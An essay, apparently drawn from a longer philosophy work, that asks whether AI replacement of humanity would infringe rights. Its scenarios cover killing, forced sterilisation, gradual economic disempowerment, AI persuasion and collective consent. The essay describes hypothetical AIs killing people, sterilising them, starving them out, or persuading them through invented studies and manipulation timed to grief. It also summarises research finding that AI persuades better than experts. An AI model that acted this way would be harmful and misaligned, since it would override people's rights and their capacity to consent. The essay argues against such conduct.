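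Tim Burkhardt's *Epicureanism and the Wrongness of Killing* (2019) offers an argument that even a convinced Epicurean could accept. Nobody has conclusive proof that death is harmless. If we knew that death harmed people, we would have a reason, grounded in their interests, not to kill them, so the possibility that it harms them already gives us some reason of that kind. Burkhardt compares this to a blindfolded man about to swing a bat at a piñata, who can't tell whether his friend is within reach. The man has a reason not to swing, for her sake, even if she is actually across the yard. Burkhardt claims only that this reason exists, not that it is strong, and he thinks it plausible that it weakens as one's evidence for Epicurus's view grows. Such a reason falls well short of a right to life, although in case 1 the killer would be taking the risk with everyone alive.

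An act can also infringe a right without harming the person who holds it. A landlord who secretly reads a tenant's diary and puts it back may do her no harm, yet he infringes her right to privacy. On a respect account, a killer makes a decision that belonged to the victim, whether or not death leaves the victim worse off. Colgrove (2019) defends Marquis's account too, arguing that its supporters could accept the principle behind the Epicurean challenge and still attribute the wrongness of murder to the loss of the victim's future.

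Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies gives little support to replacing humanity. If people lose nothing by dying, possible successors also lose nothing by never existing. A defender of replacement could reply that the successors' happiness would make the world better, even though nobody would be deprived without it. But the same is true of the happiness that the people who died would have had.

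### Consent, forfeiture and side effects

A few people might volunteer to die so that artificial beings could take their place, but they could waive only their own claims.

People can also lose the claim through their own actions. In *The Ethics of Killing*, an earlier book, McMahan mentions self-defence, war and punishment as cases in which people might think a killing justified because of what the victim has done. Such liability depends on what a particular person has done. Torres describes a radical environmental group, the Gaia Liberation Front, that regards our species as a cancer on the biosphere and urges someone to exterminate it. One could argue from that accusation that people have forfeited their right to life by ruining the planet, but neither a toddler nor a subsistence farmer has done anything that could make them liable to be killed.

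The charge would be harder to dismiss if people were enslaving or destroying conscious machines. Machines with moral status might then be entitled to defend themselves, perhaps lethally, against the people responsible, but they would not be entitled to kill everyone else.

An AI might also kill people without aiming at their deaths, for instance by heating the planet with its computers until nobody could live on it. Many philosophers think killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a foreseen side effect. But a factory owner who knows that his waste will poison a village still infringes the villagers' claim not to be killed, even though their deaths are of no use to him. The same would be true if his waste poisoned everyone on Earth.

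### Singer's replaceability thesis

The best-known version of the idea that new beings could make up for killing existing ones comes from Peter Singer's discussion of animals in *Practical Ethics* (1979). In his sense, a being is replaceable if it can be permissible to kill it painlessly, provided that the killer also creates another being whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the victim's life would have. Singer thought that animals that are not self-conscious are replaceable, and he later accepted that human fetuses and newborn babies must be too. He denied that persons, who are aware of themselves as existing over time, are replaceable.

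Singer was a preference utilitarian when he wrote the book, and held that an act contrary to someone's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh it. An animal with no conception of its own future can't want to go on living, so killing it frustrates no such desire. The only loss is the pleasure it would have had, and Singer thought it made no difference whose life that pleasure occurred in. Most persons do want to go on living, and he wrote that the birth of someone else is "insufficient compensation" when that desire is frustrated.

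The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing the first edition, asked why new preferences created to replace a person's desire to live could not outweigh it, if other people's preferences can. Killing a person who wants to live and creating another who wants it just as much could leave the total satisfaction of preferences unchanged.

Singer answered with what he called the debit view of preferences. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water to drink. On this view, a new person whose desires will all be satisfied produces no credit to offset the frustrated desire of the person who died.

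### McMahan's critique

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, argues that the debit view, on which satisfying a desire merely returns us to neutral, is untenable. The view is true of some desires, such as thirst, which Bernard Williams called conditional. Satisfying them matters only if we are going to stay alive. But people also have what Williams called categorical desires, which give them a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up would be examples. Everyone begins life with no desires and develops categorical ones only later. If the debit view were true of these too, then on a theory that measures well-being by preferences, nobody could be better off than neutral. Since some desires are never satisfied, no life would be worth living. McMahan adds that people satisfy their desires all the time and need new ones to go on living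 well, and that striving for things they don't yet have is often part of being happy.

Singer noticed that his view seemed to make it wrong to have children, because every child will have some desires that are never satisfied. He avoided this by accepting that pleasure, love, knowledge and other things have value whether or not anyone wants them, and that this value can make a new life worth creating. According to McMahan, this makes persons replaceable again. If the pleasure in a new life can outweigh that person's own frustrated desires, the pleasure in one or more new lives can also outweigh an existing person's desire to go on living. Singer could prevent this by holding that no amount of pleasure outweighs a frustrated desire, but then it would be wrong to have children after all.

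Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who counts pleasure and pain instead of preferences. McMahan now thinks this makes no difference to whether persons are replaceable, which depends on whose benefits a utilitarian counts. Persons are replaceable if benefits count even when they go to people the act itself creates, but not if benefits count only when they go to individuals who exist, or will exist, whatever one does. But under this restriction, a utilitarian has no reason, apart from effects on others, to avoid creating someone whose whole life would be misery, which Singer and McMahan both find unacceptable.

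McMahan also rejects Singer's appeal to the non-identity problem. Singer agreed with Parfit that it can be just as wrong to have a less happy child instead of a different, happier one as to deny the same benefit to a child who is already on the way. McMahan answers that the options in these choices involve the same number of people, whereas a choice between sparing a being and replacing it is also a choice about whether to create anyone. Saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 adds 60 years of good life, as does creating a person who will live to 60, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong. This matters for extending Shiller's argument to case 1, because Shiller compares possible future populations, and a reason to prefer the happier of two such populations is not a reason to kill people who are already here.

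McMahan nevertheless believes that some human beings are replaceable, though on different grounds. He thinks the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and how closely they are connected to their later self through psychological links such as memories, beliefs, desires and character traits. A newborn has little more than a continuous consciousness to link it to its future, so it has only a weak interest in living. A reason to have a different, better-off child could override that interest if the two could not both live, particularly if the newborn had a condition that would make its life short and of poor quality. Adults have far stronger connections to their future and usually much more good ahead of them. McMahan also holds that the reason to give someone a good in which they already have an interest is stronger than the impersonal reason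 to create someone else who would enjoy it.

These claims make it wrong in almost every case to replace one person with one better-off person. But if killing one person were necessary for a great many happier people to exist, the combined reasons to create them could outweigh that person's interest in living. This is partly why McMahan rejects every form of utilitarianism. He thinks the best way to protect persons is to accept constraints against harming or killing anyone who has not made themselves liable to it. He doubts that any constraint is absolute, so replacing a person might be permissible in extreme conditions, but he expects that in practice it never would be.

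His view has an uncomfortable consequence for the argument's first premise. He thinks there may be no constraint against killing a fetus, and he considers newborns replaceable in some circumstances. In case 1, he could therefore give a parent much stronger protection than the baby in the next room. Anyone who wants the right to cover both has to base the baby's claim on something else, perhaps the future that Marquis thinks the baby would lose.

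### Replacing people with artificial persons

Singer's opponents usually make this point with examples of animals, babies or a single adult. Dale Jamieson described a version about all of humanity in 1984. According to what he called the Replacement Argument, a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) includes replacement by machines. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines, so that the future contains slightly more total well-being. Traditional utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce a greater sum of well-being, so they have to call this act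 right if it produces the greatest sum. Knutsson's Suboptimal Paradise is even harder to accept, because the people killed in it live in a world without suffering.

One utilitarian response is to make the outcome sound better. Knutsson translates a passage by the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who asks why "we" should not step down for beings who are wiser, more peaceful and more capable of joy, and pictures a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never defended killing everyone to bring this about, and he may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind. The passage might persuade someone to step down voluntarily, but it gives no reason to force anyone else to do so.

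Utilitarians can also say that good people should adopt habits and rules that would stop them from ever killing everyone, because people who calculate case by case tend to do more harm. Knutsson replies that the killing would still be right by the utilitarian standard, even if a well-trained person couldn't bring themselves to do it. He adds that a utilitarian might recommend calculating case by case when the stakes are so high.

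Knutsson finds it less objectionable to kill to prevent something bad, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder bystanders, than to kill to create more happiness. He isn't neutral on this question, because he believes that positive well-being doesn't exist. But someone who thinks happiness is real can still agree that the bystanders have something at stake that beings who don't yet exist do not.

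McMahan's account supports that distinction. Before anyone builds them, artificial persons have no interest in living, no desires and no psychological connection to a future. So the reason to create them can only be impersonal, however wonderful their lives would be, while the reason not to kill a living person rests on an interest that person already has. Chappell partly agrees. He doubts that we can care about merely possible people for their own sakes, and suggests that we might want them to exist for the sake of the world. He allows that they might be interchangeable, as long as a theory doesn't treat actual people that way.

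The problem of numbers is much worse when the replacements are artificial. Torres reports a longtermist estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If each of them adds even a little to an impersonal reason for replacement, the total will outweigh any fixed priority for existing interests, so the case against replacement has to rest almost entirely on the constraint. McMahan's confidence that replacement is never permissible in practice is also less reassuring here, because the extreme conditions he sets aside as unlikely are much like the ones that supporters of artificial successors hope to bring about.

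McMahan's view that moral status comes in degrees raises another difficulty. He thinks that status depends on psychological capacities, and that constraints are stronger when they protect beings of higher status. A defender of replacement might infer that humans would stand to superintelligent machines as animals now stand to humans, and would be replaceable for the same reason. What McMahan says about newborns doesn't support this inference. He regards a newborn's interest in living as weak because so little connects it to its own future, not because cleverer adults exist. An adult's memories and plans would connect them to their future just as strongly after a superintelligence arrived. McMahan would have to say more to rule out a status above that of persons, but even if there were one, persons would not necessarily lose the protection they have now.

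By the same test, some conscious machines might be replaceable. An AI that formed no plans and kept no memories from one hour to the next would have only a weak interest in its own future, however intelligent it was. If the artificial persons already existed and had strong interests, killing people to free resources for them would not be replacement in Singer's sense. It would be more like a surgeon killing one patient to save five others with the organs.

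### One killing, and eight billion

Suppose Ana is 40 and would live for another 40 years at a well-being of 60 units a year, for a total of 2,400 units. An AI kills her painlessly in her sleep and uses the energy that would have supported her to run Bo, an artificial person who lives for 40 years at 80 units a year, for a total of 3,200. On the total view, the exchange is an improvement of 800 units. But Bo's happiness doesn't benefit Ana, and if the AI had left her alone, Bo would never have existed and so could not have had a complaint.

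A utilitarian can give Ana's death more weight. Chappell suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans and projects, as well as preventing future goods. If that adds 1,000 units to the harm of killing Ana, the exchange becomes a loss of 200, though a second successor as happy as Bo would make it a large gain again. Giving priority to existing interests, as McMahan does, has a similar effect. If Ana's 2,400 units counted ten times over, it would take eight successors like Bo to outweigh them. These adjustments raise the number of successors needed to outweigh her death, whereas a constraint rules out the exchange even when the gains outweigh the losses.

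Now the AI does the same to everyone, one person at a time. With one successor each and no adjustments, the gain is 6.4 trillion units. With the tenfold priority, the AI needs a little over 60 billion successors for the gains to exceed the losses. The gains and losses grow at the same rate, so if Bo's existence didn't justify killing Ana, eight billion repetitions don't justify killing everyone, unless the whole series produces some benefit that no single exchange could. *Separate people have independent value*, a later post by Chappell, defends the idea that five deaths by torture are five times as bad as one, other things being equal. He thinks only views that add up harms this way fully respect the separateness of persons. By that reasoning, eight billion killings like Ana's are eight billion times as bad as one.

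It is less clear whether killing everyone is a further wrong, beyond the wrong of killing each person. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that only the process of going extinct can be bad, so "extinction" just names the largest possible death toll of a catastrophe. Similarly, killing everyone doesn't seem to violate individual rights in any way that the separate killings don't. The last person to die has the same claim not to be killed as the first, and nobody has an extra claim not to be killed along with everybody else. This doesn't settle whether humanity as a whole has a claim.

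Each killing can still be worse for its victim because everyone else is killed too. If only Ana dies, her daughter may grow up and someone may finish her research, but if everyone dies, those hopes fail too. Nobody would be left to make amends by honouring what she had wanted.

Killing everyone at the same instant would in one respect do less harm than killing only Ana, because nobody would be left to grieve. If killing were wrong mainly because of its effects on survivors, killing everyone at once would therefore be less wrong, per victim, than killing Ana. That is a good reason to think killing is wrong because of what the killer does to the victim.

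Suppose the AI kills everyone except one village of 500 people, who go on to have children. Humanity survives, as it would in the small communities that Shiller was willing to preserve. But everyone outside the village has the same complaint as Ana, so the right not to be killed counts against this outcome almost as heavily as against extinction.

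## Extinction without killing: births, livelihoods, persuasion and consent

In cases 2, 4 and 5 nobody has to die early, and in case 3 people may die early without anyone setting out to kill them. The right not to be killed offers little protection against these routes, so any objection to them has to rest on other rights.

### Preventing births by force

The mass sterilisation in case 2 infringes at least two rights. The right to bodily integrity protects people from any operation or drug they have not agreed to. The right to reproductive autonomy lets people decide for themselves whether and when to have children, given a willing partner. It combines a liberty to have children or not with a claim against others taking that decision away. It does not oblige anyone to supply a partner or pay for fertility treatment.

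An AI could infringe reproductive autonomy without shortening anyone's life or even touching anyone's body, for instance by keeping men and women on separate continents. Suppose someone puts a tasteless contraceptive with no side effects into a city's water supply. The residents are as healthy as before, but couples who wanted a child can no longer have one, and many people build their lives around having children. Residents who never wanted children lose less, but someone else has still made their decision for them.

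A woman of 70 can no longer lose her fertility, though she may lose the grandchildren she hoped for. Children are already victims, because adults can infringe in advance what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called "rights-in-trust", which a child can't exercise yet. Someone who sterilises a six-year-old has infringed a right that she would have used at 30.

Reproductive autonomy may have limits. In *One Child* (2016), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that nobody has a right to more than one biological child, because of the damage a growing population does. If every couple had exactly one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and 33 halvings would reduce eight billion people to about one. But Conly's reason for the limit would stop applying long before the population got that small.

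Most people who favour extinction reject force, and would therefore reject case 2. Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that it is always wrong to have children, and that it would be better if humanity died out because no new people were born. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes this as an extreme version of the view that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting. Benatar distinguishes killing-extinction, in which people are killed until none remain, from dying-extinction, in which people die naturally and no new ones replace them. He accepts only dying-extinction, and wants people to bring it about by choosing not to have children.

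The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement takes a similar position. It asks people to stop having children until no humans are left, under the motto "May we live long and die out", and endorses no method that would cause suffering or cut lives short. The Gaia Liberation Front, which calls for extermination, is a rare exception.

Benatar's distinction doesn't rule out case 2 by itself, because mass sterilisation produces a dying-extinction that nobody has chosen. His view of birth even suggests an argument for it. If every birth seriously harms the child, forced sterilisation might count as protecting others from harm, which is the usual ground for restricting liberty. A defender of reproductive autonomy could answer that people sometimes have a right to do what is wrong, but such rights don't usually extend to seriously harming others. The better answer is to deny that every birth is a serious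 harm, as most people would deny that their own was. Someone who accepted Benatar's premise would need a further reason to renounce force, and an AI that accepted it might not have one.

### Losing the means to live

Case 3 requires no hostile plan. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how something like it could happen through ordinary competition, even if no AI system ever sought power. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so most production is by people and for people.

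If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for nearly all human work, this dependence weakens. Firms that insist on human workers and managers lose business to firms that use AI instead. As wages become a smaller share of national income, people account for less of total spending, and producers turn to the customers with more to spend, increasingly AI systems and the businesses that run them. At first people may suffer only relative disempowerment, growing richer while their share of the economy falls. Disempowerment becomes absolute when they can no longer meet basic needs. This could happen if machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or if suppliers stop maintaining the infrastructure that keeps people alive.

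Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. Output then grows to 1,000 units, but the human share falls to 3%, so people receive 30. If the price of land has also risen tenfold, those 30 units buy only a twentieth of the land that 60 used to buy. People could go hungry even if films and medical advice had become almost free.

Governments could tax the machines and support everyone, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would have less reason to do so once they drew their revenue from AI profits and automated their police and armies, because they would no longer need citizens to work, pay taxes or fight. They compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people. State support would also give governments economic leverage over citizens who had lost the means to pressure them. Companies could spend their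 profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make the political and cultural losses worse.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a more abrupt scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce in 2030 and soon outnumber humans as consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve, although nobody intended to kill them. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling births, so they don't cover the gentler version of case 3, in which people can feed themselves but can't afford children.

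Both accounts describe possibilities that depend on AI becoming far more capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises two such scenarios, says that theories of gradual disempowerment generally assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Whether the resulting losses would infringe anyone's rights is a separate question.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a classification by the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they take over the key role in determining humanity's future. Forced sterilisation is plainly domination. Being outbid for farmland looks more like incapacitation, and it is harder to say who has wronged the people who are outbid.

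Competition doesn't usually infringe anyone's rights. If a supermarket opens opposite a small grocer and takes his customers, he is worse off, but he had no right to keep them. On Nozick's theory of property, people are entitled to whatever they obtained through just acquisition and voluntary exchange, however unequal the result. If every transaction in case 3 is voluntary, like a farmer's sale of her field to a solar company, the theory seems to imply that nobody's rights have been infringed, even if the last people own nothing.

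Nozick himself did not go that far. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people could make unowned land their own by working it, at least where they left "enough, and as good" for others. Under Nozick's version of this proviso, nobody may acquire property if doing so leaves others worse off than if it had remained free for all to use. The proviso also restricts purchases, so nobody may buy up all the world's drinkable water, even from willing sellers. By the same reasoning, the owners of machines may not buy up all the farmland and leave other people to starve. A farmer who sold her field did not agree to starve, and neither did her neighbours who never owned land.

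The proviso is harder to apply when thousands of firms each buy a little land and no single purchase makes anyone hungry. But if a thousand factories each add a dose of poison to a river, the people downstream have a legitimate complaint about the combined harm, even if each dose is harmless alone. The proviso also sets a low standard, because it only requires that people be no worse off than if nobody owned land, and most people would be poor in that world. Relative disempowerment therefore probably doesn't breach it, but excluding people from all farmland does, because without owners they could at least have planted crops.

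Henry Shue argues for stronger protection in *Basic Rights* (1980). In his view, everyone has a right to subsistence, including adequate food, clothing and shelter, because nobody can enjoy any other right without these things. The right imposes duties to avoid depriving people, to protect them from deprivation and to help those who are deprived. In one of his examples, a landowner in a poor village stops growing black beans and signs a contract to grow flowers for export. The price of beans rises and the poorest families go hungry, although the contract was legal. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario is much the same, except that the land is used for solar panels instead of flowers.

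Libertarians object that a right to subsistence gives some people a claim on the labour of others. This objection is weaker if machines do the labour, unless the machines are persons with rights, as supporters of artificial successors hope they will be. Either way, property rules need enforcement. If a starving family plants potatoes between the solar panels, somebody has to drive them off, which is more than failing to help them. Near the point of starvation, case 3 therefore infringes a negative right as well as a positive one.

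It is less clear that anyone's rights are infringed if everyone has enough to live on but nobody can afford children. A guaranteed income could satisfy Shue's right for each living person while humanity died out. Some couples today have fewer children than they want because housing is expensive, and few people call this a rights violation. If someone kept prices high in order to prevent births, that would be case 2 by other means. Otherwise, the complaint would have to rest on Locke's proviso. There is a fair case for extending the proviso this far, because an owner who leaves others enough to eat but not enough to raise a family has hardly left them as good as he took.

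### Persuasion by a far abler mind

In case 4 nobody uses force or takes anyone's livelihood. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a wholly benevolent superintelligence that understands ethics better than people do. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer more than they realise and concludes that reducing suffering matters more than increasing joy. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. People can't accept this because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to stay alive.

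Metzinger offers the scenario as a thought experiment and allows that its premise about suffering may be false. He imagines the AI gently trying to convince people and predicts that they would declare war on it, whereas in case 4 the AI convinces them.

The idea of existence bias creates a problem for consent, because if agreeing with the AI counts as insight and disagreeing counts as bias, nobody can validly refuse. A surgeon may think a patient is refusing an operation out of irrational fear, and may try to persuade her, but must not operate if she is competent and still says no. People who want to go on living and having children deserve to have their refusal respected too, even if evolution explains why they want it.

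In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor doubts that there is a single correct way to teach ethics to an AI. The AI's conclusions would depend partly on what its makers meant by "ethics" and on how they chose its examples. Gloor suggests that people might accept the AI's verdict if it could persuade them "without trickery" that its reasoning matched what they cared about on reflection. If it couldn't, they would have to decide whether to trust the AI's design or their own judgement.

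People who are persuaded not to have children do not waive any claim, because they are using a liberty they already had and nobody does anything to them except talk. If the AI wrongs them, it does so by the way it changes their minds. It needs their valid consent only if it also acts on them, for instance by sterilising volunteers. But deception, manipulation and dependence can undermine a person's decision in either case.

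An AI deceives people if it invents a study showing that most lives are miserable, or hides the evidence against such a study. Someone who gives up having children because of that study has decided without knowing the facts. An AI can also manipulate people without saying anything false. It could wait until the week after a miscarriage to raise the subject with a couple, knowing that grief would lead them to accept arguments they would otherwise reject. Dependence makes it difficult to check the AI's advice or to turn it down. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems act as people's advisers, therapists and romantic partners. Someone who relied on one system for news, income and company would have nowhere to get a second opinion and could lose a lot by refusing.

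An adviser's superior ability doesn't by itself invalidate consent. Patients consent to operations on the advice of surgeons who know far more than they do. But patients can consult another surgeon, and courts can punish a surgeon who misleads them. Those safeguards would offer little protection if every adviser were a copy of the same AI. One test is whether the AI could have persuaded the same people of the opposite. If it could have convinced them just as easily to have large families, their agreement reflects the AI's aim and is poor evidence that humanity should die out.

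AI systems are already better persuaders than many experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at institutions including the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of persuader they had.

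Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, randomly chosen laypeople shifted opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems outperformed all three groups and beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Some debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group's, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

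The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message length and speed, that number fell to about 12 and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Giving someone more reasons is normally a respectable way to persuade them, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants were largely unable to tell them apart. If this holds for more important decisions, an AI could talk people out of having children even if it was wrong and didn't intend to deceive anyone.

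These effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation decision. Giving up the hope of a family is also a much larger step than changing one's mind about a policy. But the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and the AI in case 4 would have decades to hold them.

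This fading also matters for consent. People who merely decide to stay childless can change their minds while they are still fertile. An AI that permanently sterilised people on the day they agreed would hold them to an opinion they might have dropped within a year.

### Who could consent for humanity?

Even if people choose artificial heirs freely, without deception or pressure, as in case 5, humanity may not have consented to its replacement. Consent comes from individuals, and it isn't obvious how their separate decisions could become a decision for the species.

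Unanimous agreement would come closest, but infants and people with advanced dementia can't agree to anything. Most of case 5 doesn't require unanimity, because a couple who want no children need nobody else's permission. Unanimity matters for anything everyone would have to undergo, such as the transfer of the whole planet to machines. A person who refuses keeps her own claims, but her refusal doesn't oblige anyone else to have children, so she couldn't keep humanity going alone.

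Majority votes on subjects such as taxes and roads can fairly bind minorities, partly because the losers keep their basic rights and can try to win the next vote. A binding decision to end humanity would take away both. Governments are no better placed to consent, because citizens authorise them, at most, to run a society that continues, and a government can't sign away a citizen's right not to be sterilised. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about states funded by AI profits, governments would also have the least reason to represent their citizens just when the owners of the machines wanted an agreement.

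Teslo raises a similar problem about "handover" plans, in which humanity survives but lets an AI run the world. The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning it had the values they intended, they could simply ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo finds it hard to see at what point most of humanity would give its consent.

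Parents can consent for their children, to vaccinations for example, but they are supposed to act in the child's interests and leave her the choices she should make as an adult. A generation that has no children is not consenting on anyone's behalf, unless people who are never born have claims of their own. But case 5 takes several generations, and the first might sign half the world's land over to machines forever. Its children would then grow up under a bargain they had no say in.

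Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and argued that one generation can't bind the next. If he was right, each generation would have to agree again to any transfer, which would have to remain reversible. Reversing it would be difficult once artificial persons lived on the land and had their own claims to stay.

Leaving children aside, suppose that 90% of people agree to die out in favour of artificial heirs and 10% refuse, which is 800 million people in a population of eight billion. The majority may stop having children, and may leave their property to machines so long as the refusers still have enough to live on. They may also try to change the refusers' minds by honest argument. A woman who wants a baby has no claim against a husband who has joined the majority and won't have one with her.

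The majority may not kill or sterilise the refusers, put contraceptives in their water, or starve them out. If the refusers own 10% of the farmland, they have as much per head as the world had on average before. If they own only 2%, they have a fifth of that, and the majority may not leave the other 98% to machines and treat the refusers' hunger as bad luck. By Shue's standard, and probably by Locke's, the majority would have to leave them more land or make sure the machines fed them.

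If the majority respects these limits, everyone who agreed will be dead after about 120 years. If the refusers have had enough children to replace themselves, about 800 million people will remain, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself go no higher than about 40,000, so humanity would not be at risk of dying out from having too few people. To complete the replacement, someone would have to act against the refusers or their descendants.

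## Whether humanity as a whole, or people never born, have a claim

If everyone freely chose to die out, no living person would have a complaint. Many people would still think something had gone badly wrong. The people who would otherwise have been born, or humanity itself, might have a complaint. If either has a claim against extinction, case 5 infringes rights after all, and killing everyone in case 1 wrongs not only the eight billion people who die.

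### Contractualism and the unborn

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), suits this question because it makes right and wrong depend on what we can justify to each person. It holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals' own reasons for rejecting a principle count, and they can't be added together, so a million headaches can't outweigh one death. Nor can anyone reject a principle merely because it would make the world worse in a way that affects no one.

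Finneron-Burns applies the theory to extinction in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017) and, at more length, in her doctoral thesis, *What We Owe to Future People* (2015). She considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong:

1. Billions of people who would have had happy lives would never be born.
2. The only intelligent life we know of would disappear, along with civilisation and intellectual progress.
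3. People alive at the time might suffer pain or an early death.
4. They might also suffer psychologically, for example because their projects had lost their point or they could not have children.

Many consequentialists think the unborn matter most. In a blog post that Finneron-Burns quotes, Peter Singer and two co-authors wrote that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can count only the harms to people alive at the time.

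Finneron-Burns argues that extinction doesn't wrong the unborn. In her view, to wrong a person is to disregard their interests, and if people follow a principle that lets humanity die out, the unborn never exist and so never bear any burden. She adds, following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, that existence is something a person needs before they can have interests, not an interest itself. The world may still lose the value of those lives, but this is an impersonal consideration, and Scanlon doesn't allow such considerations on their own as grounds for rejecting a principle.

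In her theory, only people who will never exist lack standing. People who will be born in 2300 have the same standing as people alive today, and could object if we left them a ruined planet, so the theory doesn't discount the future.

She treats the loss of civilisation similarly. In her view, art and science matter because they matter to people, and once everyone is gone, nobody is left to miss them. If their loss is still bad, it is bad for the world rather than for any person.

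Pain, death and psychological harm are different because somebody suffers them. The people facing the operation could reasonably reject a principle that let someone remove every woman's ovaries and every man's testicles. This holds even if some of them didn't mind, because a serious enough complaint from one standpoint is sufficient. Sterilising people painlessly and in secret would also be wrong under contractualism, because the test is whether they could reasonably object, whether or not they ever find out.

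Finneron-Burns accepts that extinction would not be wrong if it had a natural cause that nobody could have prevented. If everyone chose extinction voluntarily, without anyone being harmed or losing any rights, probably no one could reject a principle permitting it, though she struggles to imagine a policy that would meet these conditions. Either kind of extinction might still be bad, because Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe to one another and leaves room for other values.

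### Could the unborn complain after all?

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly agree with Finneron-Burns about the harms to living people, but argue that nothing in contractualism excludes the unborn. They first consider two replies to her that they don't adopt. One is that we can wrong people without harming them, as a drunk driver wrongs pedestrians he happens to miss, so perhaps we can wrong people who never exist. Finneron-Burns has answered that the driver ignores a standpoint that an actual person could occupy, whereas existence isn't an interest that belongs to any standpoint. The other reply treats never existing as equivalent to a life of zero value, so that missing a good life is a loss. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that almost everything we do affects who will be born, so on this view almost every principle would deprive somebody of existence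 and hardly any would be acceptable.

Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an idea from Parfit's last paper, published in 2017. Parfit held that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing, and he proposed that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have benefited people. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that a contractualist could say the same about complaints, since avoiding burdens is at most half of what we want for ourselves, and receiving benefits is the rest. A woman who would have been glad to be alive has interests in the outcome where she exists, and we ignore those interests if we choose the outcome where she doesn't. To keep such complaints from overwhelming all others, Beard and Kaczmarek would give priority to benefits that make someone better off than they would otherwise have been.

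Beard and Kaczmarek also press Finneron-Burns on people with terrible lives. If creating someone could never bear on that person's interests, we couldn't wrong a child by bringing it into a life of unrelieved misery, yet she says in her thesis that we can. But only the miserable child exists in the outcome it complains about, so Finneron-Burns can accept its complaint and reject that of a happy child who is never born, as long as she requires the complainant to exist if people follow the principle. Beard and Kaczmarek think this requirement begs the question, but they concede that their arguments wouldn't force a contractualist to give it up, and that denying claims to the unborn is a legitimate position.

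Even if they are right, a complaint about a missed benefit is not a claim-right. Parfit's reasons are reasons of benevolence. I may have a good reason of this kind to pay for a stranger's holiday, even though the stranger has no right to it.

Giving claims to people who are never born could also weaken the case against replacement. Suppose a girl will be born in 2100 and live 80 happy years if humanity continues, while an artificial person will live 800 happy years if machines take over. If the girl can complain about never existing, so can the artificial person, who would lose ten times as much. A contractualist who compared their individual complaints would have to favour the artificial person. Beard and Kaczmarek's priority rule would still protect the people alive before the replacement, but the girl's claim would add nothing to that protection. If neither she nor the artificial person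 has a claim, living people's complaints don't have to compete with those of possible successors.

### Explaining the intuition against extinction

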